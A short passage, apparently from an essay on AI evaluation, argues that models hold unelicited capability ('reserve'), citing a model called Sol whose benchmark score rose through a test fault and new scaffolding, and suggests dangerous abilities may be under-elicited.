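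Some of the apparent reserve comes only from a fault in the tests. Sol could raise its score from 13% to 38% by keeping its reasoning between moves. It already did this in ChatGPT and Codex, so users had that ability before it appeared in the benchmark results. The rest of the rise is better evidence of a reserve because it came from a new method of play, even if the 95% is somewhat generous.

Models probably have a large reserve of untapped ability on long or unfamiliar tasks and a small one on the tasks developers train on most. Most tests cover routine programming, where little of this reserve is likely to be found. There may be more in dangerous abilities, since developers have less commercial reason to draw them out and often train models to refuse such requests. A firmer answer would require laboratories to keep their 2026 weights and let testers run them in 2028 scaffolds. If the reserve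 is large, many abilities first seen in 2027 or 2028 will turn out to have been possible with 2026 weights.
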